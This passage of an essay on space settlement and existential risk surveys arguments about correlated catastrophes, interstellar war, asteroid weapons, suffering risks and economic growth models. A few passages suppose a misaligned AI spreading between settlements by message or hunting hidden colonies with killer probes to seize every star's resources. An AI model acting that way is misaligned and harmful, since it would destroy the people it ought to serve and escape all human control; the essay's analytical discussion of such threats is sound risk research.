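| Nuclear war | With difficulty | Very unlikely | Mostly independent failures |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, aboard ships | Unlikely, though its design could travel by radio | Common cause within the solar system, mostly independent beyond it |
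| Misaligned AI | Yes | Probably, by message or spacecraft | Common cause, or any settlement if each can build it |
| Hostile self-replicating probes | Yes | Yes, unless defences stop them | Any settlement can destroy the rest |
| Vacuum decay | Yes | Yes, at almost the speed of light | Any settlement can destroy the rest, if anyone can trigger it |

A disease could reach Mars before anyone noticed symptoms, but on a four-century voyage symptoms would appear long before arrival. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space falls into a more stable state. The change would spread outwards as a bubble that nobody could see coming, destroying all matter in its path.

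Misaligned AI is the most important case because Ord rates it as the largest risk. In *The Precipice* he treats it as almost completely correlated between planets. Rendall (2024) questions this in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. An AI that spreads by radio needs someone to receive it, and some settlers would probably cut off contact, whether for religious reasons or to keep humanity alive. They might also have their own advanced AI to block messages.

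His argument amounts to replacing the floor c with c × h^n, where h is the chance that the disaster reaches a given settlement and n is the number of settlements. If c is 1% and h is 90%, five settlements reduce the floor to 0.59% and fifty reduce it to 0.005%. This works only if settlements escape independently, and an AI that found a way into one hidden settlement could probably get into the others the same way.

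A commenter on Rendall's post pointed out that an AI could send a killer probe, which would need no receiver. A probe could be so much lighter than a crewed ship that pursuing settlers would take far less energy than moving them. Rendall replies that hunting down hermits would require strange motives, and that defenders would have time to see a probe coming. The motive may not be so strange if the AI is trying to acquire every star's energy and material.

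Copying errors might also make self-replicating probes dangerous, though Wiley thinks this unlikely. Sending one probe to every star would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through around 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. Engineers could also give probes much stricter error checks than cells have. These checks would not protect against someone who deliberately builds hostile probes.

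Wright and colleagues expect even probes built to kill to fail eventually, because colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to improve their defences. They add that probes able to keep up with those defences would themselves count as a galaxy-spanning civilisation. That answers their question of whether the galaxy should contain visible technology, but it doesn't show that the people in the colonies would survive.

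Rendall also asks whether a settlement could be attacked by laser from another star, which physics does not rule out. From the distance of Proxima Centauri, a mirror about 10 kilometres wide could focus an infrared beam on an area smaller than Earth. Doubling the sunlight a planet receives would take around 9,000 times the world's present energy supply, which a civilisation could gather with collectors around its star. Because the light would take four years to arrive, a habitat could escape by changing course unpredictably, but a planet could not.

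### Stone's case that disaster is almost certain

Stone, a PhD student when he wrote the essay, argues that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would almost inevitably destroy itself. He gives two best-guess figures for each of ten threats, and the last column shows their product.

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
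| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Collapse of society or of its values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Contact with another universe | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Altered laws of physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
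| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the rows are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one threat is both possible and fatal. Most of that probability comes from superintelligence, self-replicating machines and aliens, where Stone's figures depend on his belief that attack will beat defence at the limits of technology. Without those three threats, the chance is 74%. He also says 1% would be a conservative estimate for the more speculative physics. At that figure, the five physics threats other than vacuum decay add up to about 4%, so the case depends mainly on vacuum decay and whether attackers have the advantage.

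Lukas Finnveden, who replied to Stone, disputes both. He thinks that defence is more likely to win and that an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy hostile replicators before they became too powerful. He notes that Stone took the 50% figure for vacuum decay from a survey about whether it is possible in principle, and that the respondents gave much lower odds that technology could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can describe what it would do, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

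Stone then argues that even a tiny risk from each star system becomes a near-certainty over billions of years and millions of systems. Another reader, Michael St Jules, objected that this treats repeated exposure too much like tosses of a coin with known odds. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, no number of settlements will make it happen, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is impossible should never put the total risk from it above 50%. Long survival would also be evidence that the danger was smaller than feared. Stone accepted this but said a civilisation could never be sure whether its coin always landed heads or did so only 99.9999999% of the time. In the same discussion, he explained that the "probably" in his title meant just over 50%.

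Stone's remedy is a government for the whole galaxy. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every route to disaster, watch for any activity that might lead there and be able to stop it. It would also have to absorb or cooperate with any alien civilisation. Stone remarks that much of this list describes God, so humanity might need superintelligent AI first. He would ban interstellar travel until someone had solved the problem. He accepts that a faster ship could later overtake the first settlers, but he would rather not depend on persuading them.

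Ordinary government would struggle across interstellar distances. Wright and colleagues argue that people cannot act together once messages take a large part of a lifetime to arrive. A commenter called Buck proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law locally. Finnveden expects very capable AI well before interstellar settlement, and expects it to find good solutions if people first learn to align it.

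With 10,000 settlements and q at 0.01%, the risk is 63% per century. Identical monitors that prevented 999 out of every 1,000 disasters would reduce it to about 0.1%. But every settlement would share any flaw in their design, and a tyrant who gained control of them could exploit them everywhere. Both possibilities would add to the common-cause risk. Staying small could be safer than expanding, even with very good monitors. If r is 10%, a civilisation of four unmonitored settlements would have a total risk of about 0.05%.

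### Whether settlement would end the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that today's high risk will give way to lasting safety. He argues that if risk stays high, preventing extinction this century is worth less than people suppose, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only four centuries long. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) sets out an early version of this argument, and *High risk, low reward* develops it.

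The hypothesis restores the case for reducing risk only if the dangerous period is also short. The chance of surviving N centuries at 20% risk per century is 0.8^N, which is 64% for two centuries, 11% for ten and 0.0014% for fifty. If the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 extra centuries when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 2.8 when it lasts ten.

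Thorstad considers settlement as one way the time of perils might end, alongside greater wisdom and economic growth. He agrees that it would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's estimates most of the danger comes from AI and engineered disease. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He allows that people spread over many light years might have time to prepare for a threat from another system, but spreading that far would take millennia, far too long to end a short time of perils.

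A reader of an online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that constant risk makes little sense for a growing civilisation, since extinction requires every group to die. The reader admitted that growth would instead raise the risk if one person can destroy everyone. Thorstad replied that lasting survival usually requires risk to fall indefinitely and fast enough, and that anyone who expects this should explain why.

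Rendall argues that humanity can have a very long future even if only a few settlements survive. Even a 1% chance of lasting a million years adds 10,000 years to the expected future. This is a good reply to the claim that settlement could never make much difference, but people still have to survive long enough to build the settlements. Rendall suggests that some settlements might last by giving up modern technology, but a reader pointed out that on most worlds people would need advanced technology just to breathe. A settlement that refused all contact would have no one to resettle it if it died out. At a 10% risk per century, it would last less than a thousand years on average.

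Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, for example because one well-designed system is put in charge of preventing disasters. Rendall considers this omission a serious gap. If AI did end the time of perils, humanity could become safe without settling anywhere else, and settlement would account for little of that safety.

Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars*, a 2022 essay written for a research fellowship, takes a more favourable view of settlement within the solar system. He agrees that settlement would reduce the danger from supervolcanoes and leave the danger from rogue AI unchanged. He argues that a colony less dependent on Earth would be safer but less profitable. He also expects indirect benefits, such as better designs for disaster shelters.

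Another reader suggested building those shelters on Earth instead, since they would probably offer most of the same protection for far less money. A defender of settlement replied that people in a bunker can open the door by mistake, while distance keeps a colony isolated. Lankhof agreed that shelters might offer similar benefits, but thought that people are much less enthusiastic about building them than about going into space.

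## Historical and political arguments about conflict between settlements

The chance that one settlement attacks another is an assumed input in the probability models. People have used political theory and the history of states to judge how large it is. The best-known pessimists are Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres), a philosopher, and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. Both think that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely, and Harry gives a similar fear as a reason to keep everyone on Earth.

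### Torres's argument

Torres set out the argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarised it that year in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. The argument assumes that no alien civilisation can settle the universe, and it has five steps.

1. Settlers on different worlds will grow apart. Natural selection will change them slowly, and technology will change their bodies and minds much faster. Their languages, religions and governments will also diverge, until some groups cannot understand others or even tell whether they are conscious.
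2. Groups that cannot understand each other will not trust each other. Each will arm in self-defence, and the other will see the weapons as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can cause a war that neither side wanted.
3. People on Earth escape the dilemma by accepting a common authority, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Distance rules this out between stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.
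4. Deterrence will fail too. With billions of civilisations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and new weapons might destroy it before it could retaliate.
5. A settlement that merely fears a future attack therefore has a reason to strike first.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), points out that these steps show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. The possibility is enough for Torres, who favours the "maximin" rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. But the worst case of staying on Earth is extinction, so the rule supports staying only if endless war would be worse.

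For the fifth step to hold, a settlement that fears its neighbour must also be safer if it strikes first. Let p be the chance that the neighbour will one day destroy the settlement if left alone. Let s be the chance that attacking the neighbour leads to the settlement's own destruction, because survivors retaliate or because other settlements now consider it dangerous. Striking first improves the settlement's odds only if s is smaller than p. If p is 1%, the settlement must be more than 99% sure that attacking won't lead to its own destruction. An attacker that nobody could identify might be that confident, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Danaher adds that people who treat every conceivable threat as a reason to act are the most likely to strike first.

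### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He accepts that settlers will become different from one another, but expects the same of people on Earth once they can redesign their bodies and minds. He argues that if such differences inevitably lead to war, governments would have to suppress them on Earth too. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could reply that people on one planet can at least share a government. However, they can also attack each other much more easily than people at different stars can.

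Ćirković responds to the second step by arguing that aggression and territorial behaviour come from natural selection, so beings that design their own minds would probably abandon them. This argument does not resolve the security dilemma, which can arise between peaceful groups because neither knows what the other will do.

On the third step, he accuses Torres of treating settlement of the solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies as one thing. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, which is hardly an obstacle to government. He compares the delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, but this understates the difficulty. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can rule places up to about three months away by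 message and six months away by army. Proxima Centauri is more than four years away by radio. In six months, an army moving at 1% of light speed would get ten times as far as Neptune, but less than 1/800 of the way to Proxima Centauri. So Torres seems to be right that no government could rule two stars, though one might rule the whole solar system.

Torres also writes of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. Destroying a settlement would take far less. A 100-tonne craft moving at 10% of light speed would have about a tenth of the energy of a 1-kilometre asteroid and could devastate a country. The engineer Kenneth Roy (2020), in a review titled *Dark Skies*, exaggerates when he calls a space shuttle at that speed a planet killer, but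 a 100,000-tonne starship would have a thousand times as much energy as the 100-tonne craft.

Ćirković's best argument is that interstellar conquest would not be worth the effort. The attackers would be years from their supplies, while the defenders would know the area and could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same materials, and radio would be an easier way to spread an ideology. This is a good answer to fears of plunder, but a settlement that attacks first out of fear needs to gain only safety.

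### How far human history carries over

A slow attack gives the defender time to prepare, but interstellar attacks would not all be slow. If the target sees the launch, the longest warning it can have is

d/v − d/c

where d is the distance, v is the weapon's speed and c is the speed of light. The table applies this to several kinds of attack.

| Attack | Travel time | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|
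| Ballistic missile between countries on Earth | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Missile or asteroid from Mars at 20 km/s | 4 months | 4 months |
| Craft from Proxima Centauri at 10% of light speed | 42 years | 38 years |
| The same craft at 80% | 5.3 years | 1 year |
| The same craft at 99% | 4.2 years | 2 weeks |
| Laser from Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | None |

Distance protects a settlement only against attackers who lack the resources for fast weapons. Attacking a planet by laser from another star would take far more energy than a young colony could produce, but perhaps not more than an old, rich civilisation could.

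Some scholars think that democracies rarely fight each other, or that trade keeps countries at peace. Torres replies that nobody can guarantee distant settlements will be democratic or trade with each other. Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, points out that a lack of contact also removes reasons to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, do not go to war, and according to one theory, South American countries have fought few wars with each other because barriers such as the Amazon separate them.

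Rendall also mentions that war between Europe and the Americas was once difficult, but Europeans still conquered much of the Americas after voyages of weeks or months. They expected to profit and had better weapons, and their diseases killed many of the people they attacked. Ćirković accepts that a huge technological gap would favour an attacker but doubts that one could open between human settlements. The gap would probably be widest just after a colony was founded, when a few thousand settlers might face a civilisation of billions. Later, a fleet crossing four light years at 1% of light speed would arrive with weapons four centuries out of date.

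Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, argues that large-scale nuclear war now looks insane because smoke and climate change would ruin the attacker too. This reason for restraint would not apply even to settlers on Mars, who could devastate Earth without harming their own air or farms. However, they might still need Earth's supplies, and their habitats would be easy to break.

History is therefore a better guide to conflict within the solar system, where rivals could trade, quarrel over the same ice or asteroids, and reach each other within months. No two states have ever dealt with each other across a delay of years, so history offers little evidence about whether settlements around different stars would become enemies or lose interest in each other.

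### Deudney's case for staying close to Earth

Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) is mainly about the solar system. He argues that space technology has already made humanity less safe, because he counts long-range nuclear missiles as space technology. Al Globus, a supporter of settlement, replies in *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review) that this is like blaming the car industry for tanks. Roy adds that aircraft and cruise missiles can deliver nuclear weapons without entering space.

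The rest of the case concerns what settlement would do in future. Deudney lists six ways in which it could cause catastrophe.

| Danger | How settlement would increase it | A published reply | Where it mainly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between worlds | Settlers compete for resources and good locations | Space has plenty of resources, and fragile habitats encourage caution (The Space Review) | Solar system |
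| Asteroid weapons | People learn to steer asteroids towards their enemies | Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide (The Space Review) | Solar system |
| Weaker restraints | Rivalry undermines arms treaties and limits on dangerous technology, including AI | Very advanced AI will probably come before settlement or alongside it (Gottlieb) | Solar system, though distant colonies could also build what Earth bans |
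| World tyranny | Threats from nearby settlements push Earth towards a world government that becomes totalitarian | Past totalitarian states did not face much greater threats than other countries (The Space Review) | Solar system |
| New human species | Settlers evolve or redesign themselves and stop caring about people on Earth | People will probably alter themselves on Earth first (The Space Review) | Both, but more between stars |
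| Unknown dangers | More groups develop new technology | People who stay on Earth may also meet an unknown danger, and have no refuge from it (The Space Review) | Both |

The last danger is the political version of the argument about the number of actors. The fear of world tyranny is disputed, because some people would welcome a world government. A paper from the World Government Research Network argues that nuclear weapons make a world government necessary but also prevent conquest, the traditional way of creating a larger state. States also traditionally united against outside threats, but Earth has none unless people colonise space. In a chapter replying to Deudney, Ian Crawford recommends a world federation to manage the dangers of expansion.

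Deudney wants people to put off ambitious expansion into space for at least several centuries. He would keep satellites for climate monitoring, weather forecasting, communications and checking compliance with disarmament agreements, along with some modest science missions. According to the review *Is space colonization desirable?*, his approach would mean postponing Mars settlement and strengthening the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the use of space. He also favours shared lunar research bases. Bleddyn Bowen, who also reviewed Deudney's book, questions Deudney's hope that cooperation in space will spread to politics on Earth.

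Globus objects that Deudney never compares the dangers of a future with settlement to those of a future without it. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, adds that Deudney doesn't address the extinction that eventually awaits people who never leave Earth, or the coercion it might take to keep them there. A government strong enough to stop every settler could turn into the tyranny Deudney fears. Fenwick also doubts that the wars Deudney predicts would kill everyone, because the winners would survive.

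The first omission matters less if the ban lasts only a few centuries, because the Sun will not make Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions of years. Coercion, however, is a problem from the beginning. Milligan (2024) argues in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* that there is no political route to giving up expansion, and that there would be none even if the danger were ten times as great. He expects space to be neither a utopia nor a disaster, and thinks research on other planets helps people understand climate change on Earth.

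### Asteroid deflection as a weapon

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the idea of using asteroids as weapons to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, who imagined capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide and keeping it as a deterrent. Its impact would release several million megatons. They thought it would deter without causing alarm because bringing it down would take hours, so an attack could not come as a surprise.

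In the 1990s the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned of a "deflection dilemma": people might be more likely to misuse the technology for deflecting asteroids than to need it. Astronomers have ruled out nearly all the asteroids over 1 kilometre wide as threats for the next hundred years. The chance that one of the others will hit Earth in that time is only about 1 in 100,000, so even a small chance of misuse could exceed it.

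But misuse would also be difficult. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle with that radius has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc. If a 1-kilometre asteroid hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, this suggests that one passes within the Moon's distance only about once in 140 years. Even then, an attacker might have to shift its path by up to 60 Earth radii, while a defender would need to shift an asteroid on course for Earth by one at most. Asteroids 140 metres wide should come that close about every six years, but each could devastate only a region, as nuclear weapons already can.

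Globus adds that astronomers tracking asteroids would probably notice a diverted one in time to correct its course. A spy among them might hide the diversion, so Globus recommends several independent tracking systems. He accepts that asteroids would become practical weapons if a large mining industry routinely moved them, though he expects miners to process the ore where they find it. Milligan thinks the danger might last only until defences catch up, much as the risk of nuclear war peaked during part of the Cold War.

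Deudney thinks asteroids have little appeal as weapons for countries on Earth, which would share in the damage, but he worries about independent colonies on Mars and in the asteroid belt. He doesn't want to abandon asteroid deflection, because natural impacts will continue. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before NASA's DART test, he proposes banning any single government or company from changing an asteroid's orbit. A group of leading states would have the sole legal right to change orbits, and members of their armed forces would run the system together.

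Governments have no international agreement that they could use immediately if an asteroid threatened Earth. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that at first seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They later ruled out the impact, but *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) argues that the episode showed the need for such an agreement.

None of this is a strong argument against settling other stars. An asteroid sent from one star to another at 20 kilometres per second would take more than 60,000 years to arrive, and an attacker who could send it much faster would have better weapons.

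### Gottlieb's framework

Even if settlement prevented extinction, it might lead to a future not worth having. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. A future of permanent, widespread torment would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. But s-risks and existential risks only partly overlap. Sudden extinction would be an existential catastrophe involving little suffering, while a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones would contain enormous suffering without losing most of its potential.

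Gottlieb, a philosopher, offers a way to weigh survival against suffering. He borrows two ratios from the researcher David Althaus. The n-rate is a moral judgement about how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. To find their own, people can imagine creating a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else is very happy, and ask how many happy people would make it worth creating. The e-ratio is a prediction of how much happiness the future will contain for each unit of suffering. In symbols, the expected value of the future is

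V = P × (G − nB)

where P is the chance of having a long future, G is the happiness in it, B is the suffering and n is the n-rate. The e-ratio is G/B. If it is higher than n, a longer or larger future is better, and preventing extinction is valuable. If it is lower, survival without improvement makes things worse.

The numbers below are invented. They suppose that settlement makes a long future five times as likely and much larger, but halves the e-ratio.

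| | Without settlement | With settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long future | 10% | 50% |
| Happiness | 10 | 5,000 |
| Suffering | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected value if n is 1 | 0.9 | 2,000 |
| Expected value if n is 7 | 0.3 | −1,000 |

Two people could thus agree about everything settlement would do and still disagree completely about whether to go.

Gottlieb then asks how settling Mars, the rest of the solar system and other stars would each change the risks of extinction, other existential catastrophes and vast suffering. He measures the distance between settlements by travel time, because travel time affects how well they can govern each other and how easily a disaster can spread. He also asks whether spending the same money on something else would reduce risk more.

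He favours settlement, but with little confidence. One reason for optimism is that much suffering is a side effect of getting things cheaply. People want meat more than they want factory farms, and raising cattle in space would be so impractical that settlers would have a strong reason to develop cell-grown meat. But machines that do work cheaply might also be able to suffer, and settlers might have no practical reason to spare them.

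### Peppiatt's case for waiting

The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt is much less optimistic in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), which he wrote during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. He writes that settlers might spread factory farming, introduce wild animals to new planets, create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer, live under permanent tyrannies, or fight wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that expansion would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control.

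Ćirković replies to this kind of worry that pessimists leave out the happiness settlers might create, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if humans die out. The first point persuades only people whose n-rate is low enough. The second is true, but settlers could take wild animals to millions of planets that have none.

Peppiatt argues that people should not take an action now if it meets four conditions:

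- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe;
- nobody can yet reliably prevent that catastrophe;
- people can postpone the action without losing comparable benefits.

He thinks that launching self-replicating probes, sending microbes to other stars, and founding independent colonies that can expand further all meet these conditions. He is more open to settlement within the solar system, which he thinks people might govern more reliably.

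The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Ord's figures imply a 38% risk of existential catastrophe during a 500-year wait, even excluding the risk from AI. But a starship launched today would remove little of that risk, since its passengers would travel for centuries and might still need help from Earth after arriving. Colonies in the solar system could protect against many of the same hazards sooner. If people can build them, delaying interstellar launches may add little risk over the next few centuries.

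Those refuges are harder to fit into Peppiatt's argument. The independence that makes a colony useful as a refuge would also let it expand or mistreat its inhabitants with no one able to stop it. He would lift the restriction once people had demonstrated reliable safeguards against vast suffering, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that a safeguard will work for thousands of years in places beyond their reach. If no one ever could, the delay would become permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

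## Economic models of faster and slower technological progress

Peppiatt's advice to wait makes sense only if waiting is fairly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that it often isn't. They conclude that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that humanity will ever destroy itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

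### Time spent at each level of technology

Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard, meaning the yearly probability of a human-made existential catastrophe at that level. Each level includes dangers, such as ways to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. The hazard added up over all future years is the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X). The same total can be found by adding up over levels of technology instead of years:

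X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level.

Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage in which the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2% per year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 4.9%.

Faster progress reduces X if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. In this simple model, a temporary burst of progress can help or make no difference in the long run, but it cannot do harm.

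Faster progress may still look harmful at the time, because when each new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, reaching the next level sooner raises the yearly hazard. With slower progress, people would still reach those levels and would spend longer at them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that concern for the short term can justify slowing down. Someone who cares only about the next 20 years might prefer to postpone the dangerous stage, while someone who cares about the next million years should want to get through it.

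A disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924 would not help either. It might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology a second time.

### How growing wealth could buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption in return for safety. Consumption is A × x, where A now also measures the most that people could consume and x is the share of it they keep. The rest goes on safety, through bans on risky products or spending on things like pandemic detection. The hazard is

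δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α is the strength with which technology raises the hazard, and β is the strength with which sacrifice lowers it. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people put the whole gain into safety, x falls by half. The better technology doubles the hazard, the sacrifice divides it by four, and overall it halves.

How much people sacrifice for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar only about a third as much. A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so it accepts new dangers. As it grows richer, it has less use for another dollar and more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists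 already use "Kuznets curve" for the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

In the long run the hazard falls each year by a proportion

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × g

where g is the growth rate of technology. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain. Many economists' estimates of γ are above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran the model with growth of 2% a year and a hazard that is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. In this model, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever. A sudden jump forward of ten years raises this to about 65.7%. They chose some of the numbers to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

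With these numbers, the formula gives a fall in the hazard of only 0.4% a year after the peak. At that rate the hazard takes roughly 170 years to halve, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Even if the model is right, the dangerous period lasts centuries. Thorstad's calculations suggest that reducing risk today has enormous value only if that period is short.

### Dangers that come from speed itself

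In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, a reader imagined that growth stopped for 1,000 years. In the model, the hazard would stay constant, and at 0.1% a year the chance of catastrophe over that period would be 63%. The reader expected the hazard to fall nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous.

The reader was thinking of transition risk, and the model had only state risk. Stopping research would prevent the first but not the second.

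Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of progress. The table shows what happens if technology advances twice as fast through a given stage while safety policy stays the same.

| ζ | Yearly hazard | Time at this stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Halved |
| 1 | Doubled | Halved | Unchanged |
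| 2 | Four times as high | Halved | Doubled |

The middle row corresponds to the models of the economist Charles Jones, who compares risky inventions to Russian roulette. Each pull of the trigger has the same chance of being fatal no matter how fast the player goes, so only stopping helps. The bottom row applies if faster progress makes each invention more dangerous, perhaps because developers have no time to learn from one system before they build the next. That seems quite likely for advanced AI, since testing it and researching how to control it both take time.

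The threshold changes if a planner responds to the danger. Once people are making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. But this depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new pathogens can do that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their paper is far from a thorough study.

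*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 revision) examines which growth rate minimises total risk and finds that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), an article on the revision in the business newsletter 2PM, adds that the safest rate can be finite if hazards rise more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The article concludes that people should outrun risk instead of waiting. This goes too far, because a safest rate above zero rules out stopping growth for ever but could still be lower than today's rate.

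### When policy fails to keep up

Bad policy can also reverse the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, regardless of technology. The hazard is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the time from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and public institutions may well follow this pattern, because they take decades to develop and better computers do little to speed up diplomatic agreement.

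Faster growth can still improve the chance of survival when policy is poor. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people set safety policy for everyone and counted only its own losses, a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers suggests that it would begin making sacrifices about 110 years later than it should, and the chance of survival would drop from 65% to about 2%. Faster growth would still help because the country would spend more on safety as it grew richer. But better policy would raise the chance of survival by more than 60 percentage points, compared with less than one point from the ten-year jump in technology.

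Competition is another reason to doubt that anyone will choose the best policy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger from a race to build human-level general AI depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical matters. A company pays the whole cost of its extra safety and may lose the race, while everyone shares the benefit.

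The case for faster progress also depends on all technologies advancing together. It is often better to advance protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this could be quite valuable if AI that transforms the economy is close. Hurrying towards interstellar settlement would advance technology very unevenly. It would bring forward powerful engines and self-replicating machines, with no guarantee of better vaccines or safer AI, so the general argument for faster growth does not justify it.

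### Thorstad's objection and the revised model

In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner divided the economy into one sector that produces consumer goods, C, and another that produces safety, H. The hazard was

δ = k × C^ε / H^β

where ε is the strength with which consumption raises it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad calls this probably the best argument that today's high risk is temporary, but he has several objections to it.

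His main objection is that consumption is the wrong cause of risk to use in the formula. It makes sense for climate change, since people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But the people most worried about extinction mainly fear AI and engineered disease, which become more dangerous as knowledge advances, even if nobody consumes more. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula would not be a simple fix, because technology helps produce both consumer goods and safety, and the original proofs might no longer hold.

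He also doubts that moving workers into safety work would be enough. Extra workers with today's tools cannot protect Earth from every large asteroid. That would take better deflection technology, which someone might use as a weapon. He also argues that countries will underspend on safety because each would rather leave the cost to others, and because elections and human biases favour the near future.

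The 2024 version answers the main objection by having technology raise the hazard directly in the model, and the authors prove their results for that case. They say in a note that the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, and they are right as far as the mathematics goes.

His doubt about whether safety work can succeed now applies to the assumption that β is greater than α, which means that people can always reduce the hazard by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if the assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption shrinks to nothing. The assumption looks reasonable for pandemics, since better air filters, tests and vaccines would help against many diseases. Nobody knows whether any amount of safety spending would be enough for AI much more capable than its makers.

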